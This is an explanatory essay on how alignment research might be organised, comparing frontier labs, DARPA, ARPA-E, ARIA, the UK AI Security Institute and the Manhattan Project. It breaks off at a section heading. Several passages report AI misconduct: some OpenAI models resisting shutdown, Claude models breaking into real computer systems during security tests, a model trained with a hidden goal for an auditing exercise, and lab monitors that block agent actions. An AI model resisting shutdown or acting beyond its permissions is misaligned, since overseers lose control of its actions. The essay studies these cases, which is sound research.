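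Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so this share doesn't measure its total safety effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A small share isn't damning in itself, since Bell's researchers were a small minority too. But most of Bell's other scientists and engineers were developing equipment that might use the research. At a frontier lab, much of the rest of the research budget goes into making models more capable, which makes the safety team's job harder.

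In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company develops AI carefully and publishes its safety methods, putting pressure on others to match it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

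Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety and alignment team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that he favors looking at what goes wrong now, forecasting what will go wrong in the next few models, and fixing it with fairly normal machine learning research. OpenAI had no public alignment agenda at about that time, according to Arb Research, though Pachocki has since published his own account of the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August 2026 that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum (Tech Brew, 2026). His statement was much less specific than a promise OpenAI had made three years earlier.

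### Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI, according to OODA Loop. OpenAI promised them "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It was promising the kind of patient support that Kelly had given his physicists.

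OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold, 20% of the old amount would be 2% of the new one, so the team could have become a minor user of compute even if OpenAI had kept the promise.

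Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn anonymously that it never got close to 20%. Its compute came from a general budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but executives routinely turned the team down. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to the daily.dev summary *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

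In November 2023 Sutskever, a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work, though he formally left only the following May. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about compute. Most of the sources thought the shortage grew worse after the failed firing, but one said it had existed from the beginning.

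Leike resigned two days after Sutskever left, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Ten months into the four-year program, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Goldman (2024) reported that their work would become part of broader research efforts.

This is good evidence that a public promise can't protect a program by itself. It is weaker evidence that competition will destroy any long program, because a boardroom fight removed the team's sponsor, and that could happen in a monopoly too. But if the one dissenting source is right, the trouble began before the fight, and the most likely cause is that the company was short of chips and wanted them for other things. OpenAI closed the team when Leike resigned, whereas AT&T had found more money when Kelly offered to resign.

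OpenAI kept the kind of safety research that is useful for the next release but lost the program meant to look further ahead. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by calling for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop", which Kahn took to mean much more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones. At the end of 2025 the company had teams for interpretability, robustness and oversight, among others, but Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment.

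### A team that has lasted

Anthropic's interpretability group has lasted since the company's early days. Its leader, Chris Olah, was one of Anthropic's seven founders in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki. Before that, he had studied networks that process images and found neurons that responded to curves, or to many kinds of pictures connected with Donald Trump. Nobody needed these findings for a product, but Neel Nanda, who once worked for Olah and now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that the work had made it seem plausible that people could fully understand a network.

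The group may have lasted partly because its sponsor is a founder, whom executives can't easily ignore. Its research can also begin on small models, so it probably had to compete less for chips than a team studying superintelligence. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability is easy to publish, and a company with a good reputation for safety should find it easier to hire.

The group's methods also became useful to Anthropic. In one experiment, researchers there trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. Most succeeded, and the fastest was a team with a sparse autoencoder. Its member in New York finished before colleagues on the West Coast had started work. Those colleagues then formed a separate team and did less well, so the fast result may be partly due to the person rather than the tool. By September 2025 Anthropic was using interpretability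 to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, which gave the company a reason to keep the group.

None of this shows that Anthropic would protect the group in a crisis. The group's sponsor has not lost a power struggle as Sutskever did, and a program that needed a fifth of the company's chips would test Anthropic's support much more than one that could start small.

### Real models, real failures

The best argument for working inside a company is access to its models. When some of OpenAI's models resisted shutdown, even Google DeepMind's researchers could only guess why, because they couldn't look inside the models as OpenAI's own staff could.

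Companies also see large numbers of failures. In August 2026 Anthropic's automatic monitoring covered more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about 0.002% of them, or some 20,000 actions, according to IT之家. A second system marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people read only the 50 or so most serious. The telephone network gave Bell a similar supply of practical problems. An important difference is that callers could easily tell when a call was distorted, while a monitor finds only the failures it can recognize.

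On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes Anthropic had already made in response. It attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards but had not been able to train them away, which is a reason to study why they arise as well as to patch them.

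Adoption is slower than it may look from outside. Shah said that Gemini, Google's main model, is a single set of numbers that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, speaking many languages and running fast. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at meeting any other requirement, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Filters that run outside the model are easier to update.

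Nanda also pointed out that if a monitor made Gemini twice as expensive to run, Google would have to double its budget for running it. This is one reason he has come to favor linear probes, which are cheap enough to use every time a model runs. A safety team can therefore expect quick adoption of a cheap method that doesn't change the model. A new way of training based on a theory of generalization would have to meet all hundred requirements.

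Researchers can sometimes influence a company from outside. Shah said the most useful outside research for Google DeepMind had been the nonprofit Redwood Research's work on AI control. The three companies had published nothing on control by July 2024, but by December 2025 Shah expected to rely on it in arguing that Gemini was safe from some kinds of misalignment. He still called company teams "probably the biggest force for what actually happens on a technical level". He leads one, which may bias him, but it is hard to see who else could change how Gemini works.

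### No monopoly

No regulator lets a frontier lab add the cost of alignment research to its customers' bills. Of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google DeepMind is the closest to Bell's position because Google can pay for research out of its other businesses. But it too has to choose between safety research and products that compete with the other two labs'.

Companies may lose less from a long commitment than they fear. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the rules Gan tested that give safety a constant share, the lab lost little by committing to the share before anyone knew how well safety research would work. The exception was safety research that also advances capability, as training from human feedback did. But the model includes a regulator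 who sets limits for the lab, so the result doesn't show that a company would choose such a commitment on its own.

Shah objects to firm commitments because the best methods keep changing. A few years ago, some researchers wanted to train models on more writing about alignment so the models could help with it. Many would now remove that writing, because it might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or get around safeguards. This is a good reason not to promise a particular method, but it doesn't apply to promising a share of compute, which researchers could use for whatever seemed best at the time, as Bell's researchers did with their budget.

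Competition does give researchers somewhere else to work, which few of Bell's physicists had in the 1930s. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued his work there. If Amodei is right about recruitment, companies that neglect safety will lose researchers like Leike. But OpenAI knew, or should have known, that Leike was unhappy about compute, and it let him leave.

### The next release

The pressure of releases is visible at Google DeepMind, where Shah said that over the previous year or two his team had needed more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", and fewer who want to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. An independent monitoring group found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

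Shah may well be right about what his team needs, because a safeguard has to be installed to protect anyone. Kelly had the same need at Bell Labs, and he met it by giving the implementation work to people other than his researchers. A safety team that moves its researchers to implementation will get more done this year but have fewer new ideas to implement in three years, unless it can get ideas from outside, as Google DeepMind did with AI control.

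Anthropic has tried to make some room for longer-term work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* included a goal of launching "moonshot R&D" projects. The company marked that goal as complete in April 2026, after it had chosen two projects and begun work. That is a start, but OpenAI's Superalignment team also began on time and was later disbanded.

### An employer that hopes for good news

A company that sells AI has an interest in being told that its models are safe. In August 2026 Anthropic concluded in a risk report that it did not need to slow its own training, according to Tech Brew. It had rewritten its safety policy that February, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as Futurism quoted it. The argument may be correct, but it also suits a company that wants to keep developing AI. In September Amodei called on leading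 companies to slow down together, which would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than stopping alone.

Many employees own shares in their company, so they can have the same interest as their employer. Kahn reported in 2024 that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, or else forfeit shares they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about this condition, that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Researchers outside a company often judge it more harshly than those inside. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision of putting safety at the center.

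Company researchers publish unwelcome results, as Google DeepMind did on sparse autoencoders and Anthropic did in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is some reason to trust the researchers, but outsiders still can't tell what a company has left out and have few ways to test its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can ask for an external review of the company's risk report, but thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for one of the August report.

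When AT&T's managers wrongly dismissed packet switching, other people could build a packet-switched network and show that it worked. If a frontier lab's managers wrongly dismiss a claim about a model that outsiders can't examine, nobody outside the lab can show that the claim is right.

### What a team would need

To work as Bell's researchers did, a safety team would need its company to promise it a share of compute for several years, and OpenAI's failure shows that the promise has to be exact. It should state what total the share comes from, whether that total grows with the company, and what counts as safety research. An outsider could check whether the company kept the promise, because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to an Anthropic post quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

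*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Its sample disclosure lists the filters that protect products separately from non-capability research. Otherwise, a company could keep a research promise by running more filters. Anthropic's 6% covers only one week in July, and a safety team is most likely to lose its chips just before a release, so the auditor should also check the whole year.

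The promise has to hold even after the person who made it leaves. A company could require its board to approve any cut and record the reason. Anthropic already publishes an archive of its roadmap's past goals and gives the full roadmap to its board, the trust and all full-time employees. Anyone can compare successive public versions and ask what happened to a project that disappeared. If neither of the two moonshots is still running in 2028, the company should be able to explain what it learned from them.

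Researchers would also need colleagues whose job is to put results into the company's models, so that each release doesn't pull researchers away from their research. The number of people who started a long project and were still working on it after two major releases would be a more informative sign of whether this is happening than job titles, which won't show it.

The last condition is freedom to publish findings that embarrass the company, unless someone independent agrees that publication would be dangerous. Researchers could register important studies with an outside body before they know the results, so that the body could later see which ones the company had not published. Former employees should be free to talk, and outsiders can check whether they are by reading the agreements that employees sign.

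Most of these checks require someone inside the company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, so that they could monitor figures such as the division of compute. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the first evaluators had started work. They could also look at project lists and staff records, but Anthropic invited them voluntarily and could presumably ask them to leave.

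According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' capabilities and risks. These requirements don't yet stop a company from disbanding a safety team like Superalignment.

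## How does DARPA direct research it does not carry out?

A government that doesn't want alignment research to depend on a company's promises could fund the research itself without building a laboratory. The Pentagon set up the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and gave it no laboratories. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), DARPA had about $3 billion a year and nearly 100 program managers. Each manager designs, funds, steers and ends a set of projects at universities and companies, and leaves the agency after three to five years.

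### Hiring people to break in

In the early 2010s the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher led a DARPA program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). In 2011 researchers demonstrated the problem it addressed by taking over a car's computers without touching the car. One of their methods was a CD with a song that played perfectly on a PC but ran the researchers' code when someone played it in the car.

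For decades, computer scientists had hoped to prove mathematically that a program had no bugs an attacker could use, but they could do this only for programs too simple to be useful. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) explain in *The HACMS program* why this was changing. Computers were faster, and people other than the inventors could now use the proof tools. The software that does much of the searching had also improved. On the same machine, the best such program from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, and the best from 2011 took 40. Researchers had already proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, did exactly what its specification required.

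A DARPA manager has to defend an idea like this before she can spend money on it. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for the purpose. In substance, DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* asks:

1. What is the goal, in plain language?
2. How do people do this now, and where do they fall short?
3. What is new about the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would benefit from success, and how?
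5. What could go wrong?
6. What is the budget?
7. What is the schedule?
8. Which tests, midway and at the end, would show success?

The goal of HACMS was vehicle software that nobody could break into remotely. Engineers usually tested their code and patched it after an attack, but testing cannot cover every state a large program can reach. DARPA had an unusually good answer to the eighth question because it could hire people to attack the vehicles.

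Before the researchers had changed anything, a "Red Team" of professional hackers got six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious flaws in all of them. While one small quadcopter was in flight, they commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. The researchers then had three 18-month phases, each ending with another attack. The Red Team also checked that the vehicles still did their jobs, because a quadcopter could be secured by making it ignore every command, including its operator's.

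Several outside groups shared the work on aircraft. Galois, a software company, designed a programming language that rules out a common class of bugs, and an Australian laboratory wrote a new operating system. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota made tools for checking the design as a whole. After 16 months the quadcopter had most of its old functions and about 80,000 lines of the new code. The researchers had proved that it would discard any message without the right credentials. The Red Team had another six weeks and all the source code but could not break in. The rules excluded attacks on the hardware, and an enemy could still have jammed the radio.

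HACMS also had a possible user from the start. DARPA paired each vehicle open to all the researchers with a restricted one. The quadcopter was paired with Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots, and people with access to the helicopter applied the methods to it. Verified components held up under attack there too, Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British program that builds on this work.

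### Changing and ending projects

The groups working on the quadcopter cooperated, but DARPA managers often fund competing teams so they can shift money toward whichever is doing best. The best figures on how managers use this power come from ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's smaller copy of DARPA, which opened its internal records to researchers.

ARPA-E's program directors mostly renegotiate projects, although DARPA-style managers have a reputation for killing them. The directors meet each team at least once a quarter and rate it green, yellow or red. The National Academies report that directors ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. (The same chapter elsewhere counts only 234 completed projects, which would make it 11%.) Directors changed milestones far more often. At least 45% of projects gained or lost one, and the true share is probably higher, because the database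 often didn't record changes to a milestone's target or date. On average, directors extended a project by half a year and added $0.2 million to an award of about $2.3 million. After a red quarter, a project had about a one in three chance of a better rating in the next.

*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that directors responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that they shortened or cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up the same size without a cut. This is consistent with directors cutting the right projects, but cuts also make it harder to produce results, and the same projects can't be rerun without the cuts.

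Directors also overrule their reviewers. About half of the projects ARPA-E funded would have missed out if it had funded only the proposals with the highest scores. In later work, Goldstein and Kearney found that directors tend to choose proposals that reviewers disagree about, and that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance. This should encourage funders of alignment research, because reviewers who disagree about what alignment is will disagree about most proposals.

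All of this describes one agency over its first several years. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts working at agencies of this type for 11 years, then helping to start another, and only then realizing how little anyone knew about what makes them work.

### How much understanding does DARPA want?

Regina Dugan, a former director of DARPA, and her deputy, Kaigham Gabriel, placed the agency in Pasteur's quadrant in their 2013 article *"Special Forces" Innovation*. They wrote that a DARPA problem should be too hard to solve without advancing the science, and that an urgent need for the result focuses the scientists.

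HACMS meets that description, since its teams had to invent languages and proof tools. But the description sets a lower standard than Stokes's, because a DARPA manager can treat understanding as just a means and has little reason to keep funding it once the quadcopter is secure. By contrast, Shockley's managers at Bell Labs let him work out a theory of the transistor after the lab already had a transistor that amplified. A DARPA program's deadline and final test push it toward Edison's quadrant, even if it begins in Pasteur's.

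In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019) argue that the DARPA model suits mission-driven research on technologies near the bottom of the S-curve, where the existing system of companies and funders leaves good ideas unexplored. The S-curve is the common pattern in which a technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit.

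Alignment seems to meet all three conditions. It has a mission, its methods are young, and frontier labs have reasons to neglect work that won't help the next release. But it is hard to tell whether those methods are improving, because alignment researchers have no agreed measure of progress.

### Customers, milestones and memory

The Defense Department is often a ready customer for DARPA's inventions, and may pay for the prototype, demonstration and later stages as well as the research. In *The DARPA Model*, William Bonvillian calls this the "extended pipeline" and credits it with many of the agency's greatest successes. ARPA-E has no such customer. The National Academies note that in many industries, the military is no longer the main source of demand for DARPA's work.

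Like ARPA-E, an alignment program could not command its customers, which would be a handful of frontier labs. Shah's account of Gemini's hundred requirements shows how slowly even a willing lab changes its main model. A regulator could create demand by requiring a safety case that the labs could not complete without the research. Otherwise, the program manager would have to involve a lab from the start, as HACMS involved Boeing, and accept that the lab would influence the choice of problems.

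Milestones cause a different problem, which is that a team that has to report every quarter will prefer work that produces something to show every quarter. Shannon would probably have had little to report in most of the years he spent on his theory of communication. ARPA-E's staff try to reduce this pressure by asking a team that misses a milestone what it has learned, and they may then change or drop the target. That helps if the director understands the research well enough to tell a useful failure from an excuse.

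When a manager leaves, she takes much of this understanding with her. ARPA-E directors serve three years and typically spend the first 12 to 18 months running inherited projects and designing new ones. Since a project lasts two or three years, many directors leave before the projects they chose finish. 70% of projects changed director at least once. Changing director had no measurable effect on whether projects ended early or met their milestones, and projects with a new director were somewhat more likely to lead to a patent application. Technical contractors who stay on probably help with the handover.

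But these records cover single projects over a few years, so they can't show how turnover affects research on a question that takes fifteen years to answer. DARPA deals with turnover by keeping permanent offices, which may pursue one theme for decades through a series of programs. The National Academies thought ARPA-E's budget was too small and uncertain for it to do the same.

### DARPA and explanations

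DARPA has tried to make neural networks understandable before. Its explainable AI program, XAI, ran from 2017 to 2021, first under David Gunning. It funded about a dozen teams to build systems that could explain their decisions to analysts sorting through images and video or to people supervising autonomous machines.

To compare the teams, Gunning's program ran experiments with users. These tested whether people who were given an explanation did the task better, could predict the system's behavior, or trusted it when they should. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained themselves, and that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough, and no single type suited everyone.

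These measures make sense for an analyst with a job to do, but they don't show that an explanation accurately describes the network. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several popular methods of highlighting the parts of an image behind a network's decision. Some of the methods produced nearly the same picture after the researchers replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones. A person could find such a picture helpful and convincing even though it had almost nothing to do with what the network had learned. For alignment, trusting a false explanation is the more dangerous mistake, and a milestone based on users' performance could miss it.

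In July 2025 the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* called for DARPA to lead a new program on interpretability, control, and robustness against deliberate attempts to make a system fail. DARPA was to work with the NSF and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA already had programs on parts of this work, including AI Quantified, which looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and SABER, which is building a red team to attack the AI in battlefield systems.

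The plan gave the new program no budget, deadline or final test, so a manager would have to answer most of Heilmeier's questions. She would find robustness the easiest, because a team can count how many attacks succeed, but with interpretability she would face Gunning's problem again.

### Safeguarded AI

Britain modeled its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on DARPA, and in February 2026 ARIA made Kathleen Fisher its chief executive. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI program had started in 2024 under David Dalrymple. He wanted to let a powerful AI help run something like a power grid without anyone having to trust it. The AI would have to supply a proof that its output met a specification, and a "gatekeeper" would check the proof. The specification might limit the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. This could work because a program that checks proofs can be small and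 simple, even if finding the proofs takes a very capable AI. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would help persuade governments to allow powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

In November 2025 Dalrymple was about to choose a team to develop specialized AI for ARIA's Safeguarded AI program. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls telling colleagues that he would probably choose nobody, because frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the skills he needed. The agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says it had not occurred to him that he could. The chief executive agreed on a call, and the £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

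ARIA then cancelled a planned round of funding for applications such as energy and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. It said the original plan had assumed developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and that events had proved this wrong. Ammann added that governments had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed eight new projects, worth £22 million, to prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They include work on code in millions of Android devices and on containing AI agents.

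The November 2025 decision shows an advantage of the DARPA model, since a funder tied to its original plan might have spent £18 million on skills that frontier labs were about to produce anyway. But the program also moved away from the harder part of its subject. It set out to make powerful AI safe to use, and its main demonstrations will now show that particular pieces of software are correct, which is the HACMS problem on a larger scale. ARIA's reasons were the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, and both are plausible. But the move is also what we would expect if managers drift toward work they can test. Ammann lists as an open question whether alignment methods will keep working as models improve, although the program's plan for using AI depends partly on the answer.

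The program's leadership has also changed. Dalrymple handed it to Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) defends such handovers by arguing that fixed terms make directors drop projects that aren't working. Ammann had been involved from the start, so this handover probably caused little disruption. By December, however, ARIA listed no program director on the program's team, though it still listed Dalrymple as technical advisor. The program is due to end a year later.

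### An open call

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, instead published a broad research agenda for its Alignment Project and invited proposals from many fields, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. It funded about 60 projects with £27 million, some of it from AI companies. The projects received an average of about £450,000 each, compared with £2.75 million for ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects.

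Spreading the money this way protects the funder from one person's mistakes. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme relied on Dalrymple's belief that mathematical proof was the right way to make AI safe, and everyone it funded had to work within that belief or whatever replaced it. Sixty teams can hold incompatible views of what alignment is, which seems appropriate while nobody knows who is right.

The drawback of an open call is that a grant holder mainly has to finish the project she proposed. If a theorist on one grant proves something that an experimenter on another could test, a DARPA manager would be expected to notice, introduce them and find money for the test. Under an open call, this may happen only if the two meet. A funder could combine the two methods by making many small grants first, then hiring a manager to build a program around the few results that other people can use.

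### Can a manager write the exam?

HACMS worked partly because its goals had exact definitions. A program either can or can't read memory that it shouldn't, so researchers could state the property, prove it and invite the Red Team to find an exception. Nobody can yet define "does what its users intend" as precisely for an AI system. A manager who needs a milestone will be tempted to substitute a goal she can define, and her teams will then compete to meet that goal instead.

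In deconfusion, the definition may even be the result. Much of MIRI's achievement with logical induction was finding a good standard for probabilities in mathematics. A manager who could have put that standard in a contract would have had no need for much of the research.

She could do better with a theory that is ready to make predictions. Suppose a team thinks it knows why some models that learn to stop at one restriction also stop at others. The manager could pay a rival team to train ten models on different data, then ask the theorists to predict which will stop in a setting that neither team has tried. If their predictions are no better than chance, she should ask what they have learned and consider ending the project. The rival team could also get full access to the theory, as the Red Team did to the quadcopter's source code, and try to build a model whose behavior the theory predicts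 wrongly. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment was close to the first of these tests, though they chose the test themselves.

This kind of milestone rewards understanding, because a team can't meet it by making one model behave well. But the rivals can only build failures they can think of and recognize. If Hubinger is right about models whose work people can't check, a theory could pass every test a manager can set during her three years and still be wrong about the systems that matter most.

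Agent foundations is mostly not ready for such tests, so a DARPA-style manager would probably either reject it or push it toward questions that are easier to grade. Small grants without quarterly targets suit agent foundations better for now. Research on how training generalizes is further along, and a manager could start there with tests that could disprove today's theories.

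## What did the Manhattan Project know at the start, and could alignment copy it?

DARPA divides its money among many programs. A government that badly needed one result could instead run a mission program, a large, centrally directed effort to reach one stated technical goal. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. The Army took over the work in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. That speed appeals to people who expect superintelligence within a few years. Whether alignment could move as fast depends partly on how much physicists already knew in 1942.

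### From fission to the first test

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the hope of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), recounts how quickly this changed. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that uranium nuclei hit by neutrons split into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that each split released an enormous amount of energy, and Frisch named the process fission.

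Fission also releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Physicists could therefore express the main requirement for a bomb as a single number, k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After g rounds, one fission has led to:

fissions in round g = k^g

If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, the 80th round alone splits about 10²⁴ nuclei, the number in nearly half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, all 80 rounds take less than a millionth of a second. A small lump loses too many neutrons through its surface to sustain the reaction, so a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass.

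A bomb also needs a material that can sustain a chain reaction. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which can't. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up only 1 atom in 140, and nobody can separate the two chemically. In 1941 Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium, which a reactor can make from uranium-238, and soon showed that it was even more likely to fission than uranium-235.

| Date | What physicists had learned | What they still did not know |
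|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Uranium nuclei can split | Whether a chain reaction was possible |
| March 1940 | Slow neutrons split uranium-235 | Whether fast neutrons, which a bomb needs, could sustain a reaction in it |
| July 1941 | By British calculations, about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode | The true critical mass, and how to separate that much |
| December 1942 | A reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction | Whether factories could make enough uranium-235 or plutonium |
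| Early 1943 | The general theory of a fission bomb | Exactly how many neutrons a fission releases on average |
| July 1944 | The simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium | Whether the alternative design would work |
| July 1945 | The alternative design worked | |

The goal hardly changed during these years, but physicists were far from sure they could reach it. Henry Smyth, who wrote the government's account of the project in 1945, recalled that equally able physicists had often made conflicting predictions in 1940. In November 1941 an American committee estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms. Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took charge in September 1942, asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate was. He expected to hear 25% or 50%, but they told him it was right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare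 for between ten and a thousand guests. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, uses this exchange to argue that nobody could have planned the project in the ordinary way.

Even so, the scientists could say what they were uncertain about. They needed to know quantities such as the critical mass and the number of neutrons per fission, and they knew how to measure most of them once they had enough material.

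### Several routes at once

By May 1942 the project's leaders were considering three ways of separating uranium-235, as well as making plutonium in reactors. In gaseous diffusion, a uranium gas passes through a long series of barriers with microscopic holes, and the lighter molecules get through slightly more easily. The electromagnetic method uses a magnet to bend the paths of lighter atoms more sharply. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outward. The British report of July 1941 had rejected everything except gaseous diffusion, but the Americans could not tell which method was clearly best and decided to pursue all four.

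Engineers call this strategy "parallel approaches". They pursue several routes to one goal at once because nobody knows which will work. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, warned that dropping a method early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Groves's rule was to build both if one method was good and another was promising, because time mattered more than money. He skipped the usual small pilot plants, and told the chemical company DuPont to start on plutonium production a day before the Chicago reactor first ran. DuPont thought the chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was low.

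The Manhattan Project's leaders dropped the centrifuge in November 1942 because the test model kept breaking down. Engineers later solved the centrifuge's problems, and it became the standard way to enrich uranium, so even this project probably gave up on a good method too early.

At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, J. Robert Oppenheimer also had his staff work on several designs. In the first, a gun fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to make a critical mass. In the second, called implosion, explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it evenly until it is dense enough to explode. A few people also studied a much more powerful fusion bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war. The gun looked so simple that implosion had low priority, according to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History*.

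In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Some plutonium nuclei split on their own, and in this sample they did so five times as often as in the plutonium that scientists had made earlier in a cyclotron. By July the scientists were sure that neutrons from this splitting would start the reaction before a gun could bring the two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb would fizzle. They had a gun design for uranium but too little enriched uranium to use in it. They would probably have enough plutonium, but they had no working design for a plutonium bomb.

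Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. Robert Bacher took over a division to design and test the bomb, and George Kistiakowsky led another to work on the explosives, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many of the physicists had to learn how metals flow under extreme pressure, which they knew much less about than nuclear physics. But they could build on the work of a small group that had been experimenting with implosion since 1943, and on important improvements that the mathematician John von Neumann had already suggested. Oppenheimer also kept open the option of restarting work on the plutonium gun for another month, in case the measurements were wrong.

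The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were in trouble too, because no method had enriched uranium enough. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested adding thermal diffusion, which separates the isotopes between a hot wall and a cold one. The government had rejected it in 1940, but Philip Abelson had kept developing it for the Navy. Thermal diffusion could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants worked better when fed slightly enriched uranium. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of Abelson's plant. By the spring of 1945, uranium was passing from thermal diffusion to gaseous diffusion and then to the electromagnetic plant.

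Lenfle thinks this combination very probably saved the uranium bomb. Earlier writers had treated parallel approaches as a race in which managers eventually pick the winner. Lenfle's main contribution is showing that managers can also combine approaches, move people between them and add new ones. The Manhattan Project is only one case, and a famous success, so it can't show how often the strategy fails. Other large military projects have used different strategies. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2016), in *When Project Management Meets Design Theory*, found that managers of the Polaris missile program concentrated on controlling the design process.

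### What the money bought

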